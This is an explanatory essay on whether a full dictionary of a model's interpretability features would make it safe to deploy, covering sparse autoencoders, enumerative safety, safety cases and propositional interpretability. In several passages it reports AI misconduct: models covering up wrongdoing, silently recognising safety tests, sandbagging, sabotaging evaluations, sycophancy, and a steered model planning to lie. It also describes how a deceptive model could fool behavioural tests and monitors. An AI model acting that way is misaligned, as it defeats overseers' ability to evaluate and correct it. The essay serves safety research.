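# Would understanding every feature of an AI model make it safe to deploy?

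## What does it mean to understand a model feature by feature?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained model computes internally and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because of how these models are made. Engineers choose a training procedure and a large amount of data, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model produces the right outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, remarks that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

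One popular way to fill the gap is to look for features, which are patterns inside the model that each correspond to one property or concept, such as a city, a programming error or a flattering tone. If researchers could find and name every feature, they might hope to use them to judge whether the model is safe to deploy (release for real use). Whether they could depends a lot on what "understanding every feature" means, because the phrase can describe several different achievements. To tell these apart, we need to know what a feature is and how researchers find one.

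### Activations and the residual stream

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by the model's neurons. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its own output to it:

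new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with access to the model can stop the computation at a given layer and copy out the numbers at a given position. This list of numbers is called an activation, and nearly everything that follows relies on activations.

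### Why researchers look for directions

Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. The obvious approach, interpreting one neuron at a time, worked poorly at first. In a famous early example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and language models seemed to have very many of them.

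Two hypotheses offered an explanation. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. If the direction for "virus" is due east, then the further east the arrow reaches, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing the arrow further east should make the model behave as if the text were more about viruses. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same.

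According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. On a sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, and a third must overlap with at least one of them. But a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. A model could use one for each concept, and the overlaps would cause little interference as long as only a few concepts were present at once.

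Here is a miniature case with two neurons and three unrelated concepts (the neurons may take negative values, as they can in modern networks):

- virus = (1, 0)
- violin = (−0.6, 0.8)
- Tuesday = (−0.6, −0.8)

The violin concept at strength 5 gives the activation (−3, 4), and the Tuesday concept at the same strength gives (−3, −4). Someone who looks only at the first neuron sees −3 both times and concludes that it mixes the two concepts together. The concepts are distinct, but you have to look along the right directions to see that.

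Researchers disagree about how far real models work like this. Barez and colleagues class both ideas as unproven, and note that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. Cammarata, one of the researchers who had produced the early evidence, made a more direct challenge in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that faults of architecture and weak tools had made the old image model look tangled. Cammarata estimates that in one modern language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly.

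Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its output looks simple. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

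A model can be complex even if each of its neurons is simple. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons must stay on at each token in 23 open models to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

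This disagreement has limited bearing on the report's question because it concerns MLP neurons, whereas the sparse autoencoders described next usually work on the residual stream, where no single coordinate has a special status. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts superposition in the neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream. Even a catalogue of neurons free of superposition would still be a catalogue of concepts, so it would raise the same questions as a catalogue of directions.

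### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers train a second, much smaller network to find them. This network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites an activation x in two steps as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc corresponds to one feature, and multiplying it by x measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction. The vector b_enc shifts the threshold a feature must pass to count as present. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, so most features are marked absent.

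The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant offset.

Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make a loss as small as possible over a huge sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

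The first term, the squared reconstruction error, is smaller when the reconstruction is more faithful. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The network could lower this penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. To prevent this, researchers either fix every direction at length 1 or multiply each strength by the length of its direction before adding them up.

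Suppose training has succeeded in the miniature case. The rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec are the three directions above, both offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

| What is present | x | W_enc x | f (virus, violin, Tuesday) | x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| virus at 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1.2, −1.2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| violin at 5 | (−3, 4) | (−3, 5, −1.4) | (0, 5, 0) | (−3, 4) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
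| virus at 2, violin at 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | (1.4, −0.2, −1.48) | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.64 + 0.14 = 0.78 |

When only one concept is present, the autoencoder recovers it exactly from two neurons that each looked hard to interpret. When two are present, they interfere, so the autoencoder misses the weaker one and underestimates the stronger one. Two dimensions leave very little room for separate concepts, and real dictionaries have much less of this interference.

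The penalty is needed because different sets of strengths can rebuild the same activation. Strengths of (3.2, 1, 1) would rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, just as "virus at 2" does, since the violin and Tuesday directions together cancel the surplus virus. But their penalty is 0.52 instead of 0.2, so training steers away from them. The preference for few features comes from the researcher, who assumes that any given passage involves only a few of the concepts the model can represent.

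### From numbers to names, and a test of the names

Training produces a numbered list of directions, and a feature such as number 1,013,764 has no name until someone gives it one. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and look for what they have in common. No human team can do this for millions of features, so they have a language model read the passages and propose a description. They can then check the description by having a model predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature will fire on passages it has not seen.

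A feature's label is a hypothesis about a pattern in text. It can be wrong because the feature fires where the concept is absent or fails to fire where it is present. The second error is harder to measure because measuring it requires a fair sample of everything that falls under the concept.

A feature could have an accurate label and still have no effect on the rest of the network. Researchers can test for an effect by steering. They split an activation into the part the autoencoder can rebuild and the leftover error, set one feature to a chosen value, add the error back unchanged, and run the rest of the model on the result. In the miniature case, clamping "violin" to 5 while the text is about a virus would turn (2, 0) into (−1, 4). If the model then starts writing about violins, the feature has a causal effect that matches its label. But steering usually sets the feature far above any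 value it reaches in ordinary text, so it shows what the feature can do when forced, which may differ from what it does at normal strength.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied these methods to a commercial model, the first time this had been done at such a scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), they describe training three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, roughly 12 million features were alive, meaning they fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

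The best-known feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team clamped the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

A feature for errors in code better shows how researchers arrive at a label. The team first noticed it firing on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, so "typo" was the wrong label. Steering then supported labelling it as a feature for code errors. When the team forced the feature up, the model invented an error message for a program that had no bug. When they forced it down, the model predicted the output that a buggy program would have given without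 the bug.

The team also looked for features that might be relevant to safety. They found ones for biological weapons, scam emails, sycophantic praise and secrecy. A heading that included "power-seeking" covered features for manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. When the team clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the model used a scratchpad meant for its reasoning to write a plan to lie to the user.

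Templeton and colleagues did not claim that these results show a wish for power in Claude. They pointed out that a model that has read countless stories of betrayal will represent betrayal, and that knowing about lies differs from lying. A feature for dangerous AI may be active simply because the model is explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless. They also did not claim that any of the features was useful for safety yet, or that they had found close to all of them. They thought it was more important to learn when such features become active than to know that they exist. They also thought a satisfactory analysis would probably have to trace the circuits these features belong to, which are sets of connected features or components that together carry out a computation.

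### Dictionary, log and mechanism

Suppose the tools had no faults and an inspector could ask for a full understanding of a model. The developer could hand over at least three things.

Understanding every feature could mean having a labelled dictionary, which lists every feature the model can represent with a correct description of each. The dictionary is fixed for a given model and does not depend on the conversation. It would show the inspector which concepts the model can represent. These would include secrecy, as they would for any model trained on novels and news, and also concepts that nobody expected. The model might still be able to represent a concept missing from the dictionary by combining features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could pick out by combining "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", without a separate feature for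 the city.

Another is a feature log, which records the active features and their strengths at each moment of a run. The inspector could see that the secrecy feature rose sharply at a particular word in a reply, and could ask what the reply was about. At 300 features per token, a thousand-token answer would produce up to 300,000 entries for a single layer, so the inspector would need software to search the log. The log covers only recorded runs. It also ranks features by strength, which is a poor guide to importance. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to finish about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones the answer, Sacramento, depended on. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength.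 The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the two rankings can differ widely.

The most demanding kind of understanding is the full mechanism, an account of how features cause one another and the output on every input. With it, the inspector could work out what the model would do with a request that no tester had thought of. Nobody has a full mechanism for any model in commercial use. The switching-off experiment recovers a small part of one for a single sentence. According to Barez and colleagues, current methods for tracing circuits mostly explain how a model arrives at one particular token, and they work poorly for behaviour that unfolds over a long stretch of text.

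In a rough comparison with a pharmacy, the dictionary is the stock list, the log is the record of what left the shelves and when, and the mechanism is a complete account of how the pharmacist decides what to dispense. An inspector who finds morphine on the stock list learns little, because every pharmacy stocks something lethal. The record shows that some morphine left the shelves on Monday afternoon. The inspector could predict how the pharmacist would respond to a forged prescription only with the account of how the pharmacist decides.

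Given the full mechanism and an input, one could compute the log for that input, but would need the dictionary to read it. The dictionary does not determine what any log will contain, and very different mechanisms can produce the same log on every input tested. A person who asks to "understand every feature" is literally asking only for the dictionary, which on its own may leave the model's plans unknown.

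Researchers have mostly aimed for more than an understanding of each feature. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to understand a model's mechanisms completely, by breaking the model into components and describing how they interact. Over the past year the team has turned to work that could help with safety within about eighteen months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team could measure its progress.

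## Why do some people want understanding to be a condition of deployment?

Most people who want understanding to be a condition of deployment start from a weakness in behavioural tests. A developer usually decides whether a model is fit for release by giving it tasks and watching what it does. These tests can show that a model can write a computer virus, or that it refuses when asked, but they are worse at showing why it refused. A model with good aims will give the same answers as one that detects the test and answers so as to pass it.

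The idea predates today's feature dictionaries. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah, one of the founders of the field, thought interpretability could help. Before release, a developer would use every available tool to see what the model had learned. If it had learned something dangerous, the developer would discard it and train another. Hubinger noted that this works only as long as the model is not trying to deceive the tools. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that regulators could forbid companies from deploying any system without a guarantee, for example from interpretability, that it does not behave deceptively.

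### Examining the developer

Hubinger made a broader proposal in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), based on the difference between what a model can do and what it would choose to do. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can write malware can train it on that task. If the model deliberately underperforms, it scores badly, and the training pushes it to stop. This doesn't work for finding out whether the model would sabotage its developer if it had the chance, because a model that pretends to be loyal already gets full marks, so the training doesn't correct the pretence. Hubinger therefore trusts behavioural tests of ability much more than behavioural tests of aims.

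He also suspects that catching a deceptive model could be harder than avoiding one, because the tester faces a capable opponent that would not exist if the developer had prevented deception from arising. If society settled on a behavioural standard and came to treat a pass as proof of safety, companies would have little reason to do the preventive work. The concern has since reached debates about regulation, including in *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026).

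Hubinger proposes examining the developer instead. An examiner would ask what sort of model the training produced, why it produced that one, and how the developer knows. The standard should not prescribe a method, since methods change quickly and companies would accept a neutral standard more readily. Developers could offer either a mechanistic analysis or a good account of why the training process should yield an honest model. The standard should become stricter as the model's measured capabilities increase. It should also require enough understanding to catch the failures that matter, though that level is hard to specify when nobody can point to a model that anyone clearly understands that well. In a follow-up comment, Hubinger added that the standard should concern the worst case, because understanding that holds only on average, over a narrow range of inputs, would add little to what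 evaluators learn from behavioural tests.

Nobody knew how to test whether a model was understood. One candidate was causal scrubbing, a method for checking an explanation of how a model produces some behaviour. Researchers first state which parts of the model matter. They then replace the activations in the other parts with activations from different inputs and check whether the behaviour persists. Hubinger objects that this shows that an explanation is sufficient, but not that all of it is necessary. Someone could "explain" every behaviour by asserting that the entire model is relevant. Researchers would then have nothing to replace, and the explanation would pass. A reply to the post described experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that penalise large explanations and let an adversary search for parts that the explanation wrongly left out. That would rule out the trivial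 explanation, but the method still needs a set of inputs, and it requires the understanding to take a particular form.

Auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, measure how well tools work across many models. But a developer could have excellent tools and still understand little about the particular model it wants to release.

The remaining candidate was prediction, where the developer forecasts how the model will behave in new situations and the examiner checks the forecasts. This is close to what everyone cares about, because whether a model will turn on us is a question about how it behaves in a new situation. But a developer could forecast well by training a similar model and watching what it does, which adds no understanding. It's also unclear whether success on ordinary forecasts would carry over to the dangerous situation, which the examiner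 may be unable to stage. Hubinger illustrates this difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had found when he wrote. A model could check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, so it could behave well until it was shown the right pair, and no tester could produce that pair to see what the model would do.

Hubinger suggested two more ideas in the comments. A developer could show that it can remove a bad behaviour by taking examples out of the training data without adding any, which would be evidence that it knows what the model learns from which examples. Or regulators could ask for explanations after the fact, as air-accident investigators do, and let a company proceed only if it could explain exactly why every earlier failure had occurred. The second idea is easier to administer, but it depends on the early failures being survivable.

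### Checking every feature

Enumerative safety is a more specific hope. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as using interpretability to justify the claim that a model will stay safe in deployment, even on inputs unlike any it has been given before. One way to do this would be to break the model down into all its features and check for dangerous ones.

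The attraction is that features are countable in a way that inputs are not. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains that safety researchers want to make claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals in averages:

usual claim: over inputs drawn from some distribution, the model rarely fails

desired claim: for every possible input, the model does not deliberately fail

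No amount of testing could establish the second claim directly. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits. Even a dictionary of a billion features is tiny by comparison. Since every input must produce its effects through the same features, Olah thought that by checking a complete set one by one, researchers might cover, in some sense, everything the model could do.

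Written out, the simplest version of the argument would run like this:

1. The list contains every feature of the model.
2. Every label on the list is correct.
3. The model cannot deliberately do serious harm without using a feature that an inspector would recognise as dangerous.
4. The inspector has found no such feature.
5. So the model will not deliberately do serious harm, whatever the input.

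The first two premises are about the tools, and the DeepMind paper names both as assumptions. It calls the project "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques". The other premises would be a problem even with perfect tools. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says enumerative safety could lead an evaluator to call a model unsafe because one of its features is harmful or merely has unknown behaviour. Claude 3 Sonnet would have failed that test because it has features for deception and biological weapons. Researchers at Anthropic saw this difficulty when they first sketched the idea in 2022, and suggested it might be better to claim that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits. That is a claim about the model's mechanism, and supporting it takes more than a dictionary of features. Olah called the whole idea vague and highly speculative, so it would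 be unfair to treat it as a promise the field failed to keep.

### A brain scan by 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he found it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The longer-term aim was a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit to get round safeguards. Amodei bet strongly that the field would have something like this within five to ten years.

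If those dates are right, the systems could arrive several years before the scan. Amodei proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and export controls on chips. He hoped the controls would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability. He did not want a law making the scan compulsory, at least not yet, because it was unclear what such a law should tell companies to do. Hubinger had run into the same problem two years earlier, when the examination he wanted did not exist. Amodei still expected scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

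Amodei also explained that a scan would be worth more than another behavioural test if it played no part in training. Training can teach a model to look good on whatever its developers reward, so a scan kept out of training gives an independent check, like an exam whose questions the students have not seen. He therefore advised developers to be very hesitant to train models against interpretability results, and not to consult the scan too often while adjusting the training, because each consultation makes the check a little less independent.

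The 2027 target is modest in that it only calls for detecting most problems. A method that does this is a screening test, and a regulator who assumed it detected every problem would let through the models whose problems it missed.

### A safety case built on features

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic tried to work out how a developer could use interpretability tools when it wants to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk, for models that could help to cause a catastrophe or act autonomously in dangerous ways. Such a model might also sabotage its own evaluation. In the first sketch, the developer argues that the model could not carry out sabotage without setting off an alarm based on its features.

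1. The developer learns a dictionary of features with sparse autoencoders or a similar method.
2. It picks out "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. To find them, researchers read the features' automatic labels and look at what becomes active when they instruct or push the model to misbehave.
3. A red team builds model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and a blue team has to catch them with the interpretability tools. Researchers can also suppress a suspect feature in a model organism and see whether the misbehaviour stops.
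4. Researchers steer features in the real model to check whether its conduct depends on believing that it is in a test.
5. After release, the developer watches the features of high concern. If they fire more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The developer also has to keep these features out of the training objective, for the reason Amodei gave.

This is much less ambitious than enumerative safety. The developer needs only a few of the right entries, rather than a complete dictionary, and a feature log that software reads during deployment. The plan also allows for deception features that are active for harmless reasons. The developer can class these features as medium concern, meaning they are acceptable when the model plays a shady car salesman but alarming when it vouches for code.

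The weak point is finding the right few features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature of high concern must almost never fire in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw every model. But dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its data. Researchers could look for these features in the model as it was before safety training, or in its activations while it reads transcripts of another model behaving badly. Either way, they must hope that the feature they find is the one the model would use when misbehaving on its own. A reply defending the sketch concedes that this is an open problem and suggests that the alarm might need a combination of features, such as intent to harm without any sign that the model attributes the intent to a fictional character.

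The third step also provides weaker evidence than the argument needs. If suppressing a feature stops sabotage in twenty model organisms, the feature mattered in those twenty, but a more capable model might commit sabotage without relying on that feature. Grosse offers the sketches as hypothetical examples and holds that none of them fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage.

### What developers must show today

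No major developer seems to have made internal understanding a strict condition of release. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, came closest. It said that ASL-4 models, for which the company had not yet written requirements, may need methods of assurance that did not yet exist, and gave the example of using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically. A year later AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that Anthropic's plans for ASL-4 included an "affirmative case" for safety and that one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection called for a "safety case with red team validation". A company can build either from several kinds of evidence. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in force at the end of 2025 allowed evidence from a model's internals but did not require it.

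European rules are similar in this respect. Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms. A company can meet it without explaining how its model works inside. Some narrower areas have stricter rules. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable, which rules out opaque models.

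Practice shows better than policy how much weight internal evidence carries. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from models the company had already deployed, to prepare for obligations it might face later. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. To judge whether deception could have distorted its assessment, the report considered trials with model organisms, scattered signs that the model was aware of its situation, and the model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations. Much of this evidence is about behaviour and ability. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman later wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the usual plan for such a case, which rests on capability,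 alignment and control, is inadequate for current models.

Evidence from features has since appeared alongside evidence from behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's published document about its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes two episodes in which earlier versions of the model covered up wrongdoing while features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. The notes also report that in about 6.5% of the turns in an audit, the model internally judged the scenario to be a safety test but did not say so. That is the situation Hubinger feared, at least in a mild form, and the transcripts alone would not have shown it. The features were used to interpret the model's conduct, but nobody had to understand all of them before the company could proceed.

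### Would the evidence convince anyone?

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the people in charge would withdraw a valuable model that had never misbehaved because a tool found something alarming inside it. For example, a probe for deception might fire suspiciously whenever researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape, or a trained readout might predict terrible consequences from an action that looks fine to humans. Greenblatt doubts this would be enough even if the method had excellent support in theory and experiment, which he thinks is unlikely. He thinks the evidence has to ultimately show behaviour that many people can understand.

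Greenblatt still sees some uses for the tools. Researchers could use them to find an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible, then show people the behaviour. They would have to search with restraint, because with enough effort they might make any model look bad. Evidence from inside the model could also help settle whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. The tools could also be useful if a company had committed in advance to act when a detector fires.

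Greenblatt's objection mainly concerns decisions made under pressure, in which someone must prove that a model is dangerous before anyone will stop it. A condition of deployment shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to make the case for safety, and a failure to explain the model is enough to hold it back. Grosse's alarm similarly comes with a rule for withdrawal that the company agrees on beforehand. This weakens the objection somewhat, but regulators and executives would still have to trust the tools enough to adopt the rule and to follow it even when that means giving up a product. A track record of internal warnings that behaviour later confirmed would probably build that trust better than any theoretical argument.

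### Are the models too complicated?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and a co-author reject the basic approach of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that a modern model is a complex system, and that scientists rarely understand such systems by working up from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not track individual molecules. A model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If that much compression were possible without loss, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation would leave out many of the rare, odd cases, where the dangers tend to be.

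People who want this condition also cite past disappointments in interpreting models. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different collection of text. Researchers spent months finding components involved in a single task in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

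The argument about size proves less than it seems to, because a safety inspector does not want the whole model summarized in a paragraph. In Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah imagined a faithful translation of the model into code, perhaps as long as the Linux operating-system kernel, which people could read where they needed to. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a readable summary is likely to omit the exceptions, which matter most to anyone claiming that a model will never do something.

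Potts admits that the record is also a problem for the defenders. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the problem beforehand by analysing the model's internals. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability, because he thinks those tests will inevitably begin to fail as the stakes rise.

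Hendrycks instead proposes starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to detect or change traits such as honesty. This also requires looking inside the model, so the objection counts against a rule that demands a complete account of the model's mechanism, but much less against Hubinger's rule, which doesn't specify a method.

### Useful, necessary, sufficient

People on different sides of this debate often defend different claims. The claim that some understanding is useful is now hard to deny. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, but he still considers its tools among the best available and sees them as one layer of protection among several.

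Making understanding a condition of deployment requires the stronger claim that understanding is necessary. Hubinger's reason for believing this applies to models that are good enough at deception to defeat every behavioural test. If a model is too weak to cause serious harm, evidence of that weakness would be enough. There may also be another way to make a strong model safe. In the second of Grosse's sketches, the developer assumes that the model may be malicious and deceptive, restricts where it works, and has weaker, trusted models check its output. If this works, the developer could release the model without understanding its aims. It is uncertain whether this would work against a much more capable model, so a requirement that tightens as capability grows is sensible.

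Almost nobody claims that understanding is sufficient. Hubinger wanted to keep the behavioural tests, and Amodei wanted to use scans together with training. Enumerative safety is the exception, and in its simplest form it bases the entire case for release on the labelled dictionary.

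## Why might a complete list of concepts leave a model's plans unknown?

Helpful and harmful projects often need the same concepts, so a labelled dictionary of a model's concepts may not show an inspector whether the model is safe to release. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in 2024 in response to the feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. An AI system asked to look for cancer treatments will have to think about viruses and human death whether it plans to prevent deaths or cause them, and forbidding those topics would make it useless for the job. A monitor that reports only what the system is thinking about would produce much the same report in both cases. Herd asked how much more detailed the monitoring would have to be to distinguish the two plans.

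In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Conceptual interpretability identifies the concepts a system is using, such as "cat" or "election". Propositional interpretability identifies its attitudes to propositions, which are contents that can be true or false. In Chalmers's example, a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill people or a ban on killing them. Knowing the proposition is still not enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal.

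Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" broadly enough to cover a thermostat, which in some sense represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. Using these words for an AI system therefore doesn't assume that it has a mind. The inspector can ask which beliefs and goals will drive the system's behaviour whether or not it is conscious.

### From a concept to a plan

A concept such as "virus" is neither true nor false. To form a proposition, a system has to combine it with other concepts and give each one a role. "The virus harms the patient" describes an infection, while "the patient harms the virus" uses the same concepts to describe an immune system clearing the infection. A proposition can also contain a negation, which turns a warning into an assurance of safety.

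An attitude is the system's stance toward a proposition. A medical system might believe that the virus harms the patient, as in a diagnosis, have that harm as its goal, as in an attack, or merely suppose it, as people do when they begin a risk assessment. Belief also comes in degrees. A system that believes its drug has a 1% chance of killing the patient is in a very different state from one that believes the chance is 99%.

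A plan puts steps in order and attaches conditions to them. The trial of a new treatment might have five steps: design a virus, test it on cells, obtain approval, give it to patients and publish the results. Moving the approval to the end turns the trial into a crime. Changing a condition can do the same. "Treat the patients if the ethics board agrees" and "treat the patients if the ethics board isn't looking" use nearly the same concepts.

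An inspector can identify a goal correctly and still not know what further goal it serves. Doctors treat some tumours with viruses that destroy cancer cells, but the patient's immune system may destroy the virus before it reaches the tumour. A researcher developing such a treatment might therefore want a virus to escape the immune system, and so might somebody designing a weapon. To tell them apart, the inspector needs to know why they want the virus to escape.

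### Counting the possibilities

Two entities, "virus" and "patient", and one relation, "harm", can form 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. Either entity can harm the other, the resulting proposition can be affirmative or negative, and there are three possible attitudes toward it. All 12 states use the same three concepts.

| Proposition | If the system believes it | If the system aims at it | If the system supposes it |
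|---|---|---|---|
| The virus harms the patient | a diagnosis | an attack | a risk assessment |
| The virus does not harm the patient | a finding of safety | a safe treatment | a best-case forecast |
| The patient harms the virus | an immune response | a vaccine | a forecast of recovery |
| The patient does not harm the virus | a failed immune response | a virus that escapes immunity | a worst-case forecast |

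Researchers could also look for features that represent "not" and "goal", and a large model very probably has both. This helps a lot with a single proposition. If the log contains "virus", "patient", "harm", "not" and "goal", only the role of each concept remains uncertain.

The remedy works less well when two propositions are active at once. Suppose the inspector somehow knows the roles, and the propositions are "the virus harms the patient" and "the virus harms the tumour". The "not" could belong to either of them, and so could the "goal". If a proposition without the "goal" marker counts as a belief, there are 2 × 2 = 4 readings:

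- The system aims for the virus not to harm the patient, and believes that it harms the tumour.
- The system believes that the virus does not harm the patient, and aims for it to harm the tumour.
- The system aims for the virus to harm the patient, and believes that it does not harm the tumour.
- The system believes that the virus harms the patient, and aims for it not to harm the tumour.

The first two readings would fit a good doctor. The third would fit a poisoner, and in the fourth the system is protecting the tumour. The log would have the same entries in all four cases. This count assumes each marker applies to exactly one proposition. If either marker could also apply to both propositions, there would be nine readings.

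A short list of steps can produce many different plans. Five steps can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Testing comes before approval, and approval before the first patient, in only 20 of them. If each step can also be unconditional, happen only if the supervisor is watching, or happen only if the supervisor is not watching, then every order has 3^5 = 243 versions, which makes 29,160 possible plans.

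These figures measure how much a list of active concepts leaves open on its own. A real inspector also has the transcript and common sense, and most of the readings would be implausible in context. Someone who reads the log beside a request for a cancer drug will naturally assume that the system is trying to make one. That is a reasonable guess if the system is honest, but a deceptive system would act as if the innocent reading were true, so the context would mislead the inspector in the case that matters most.

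### What adding features together leaves out

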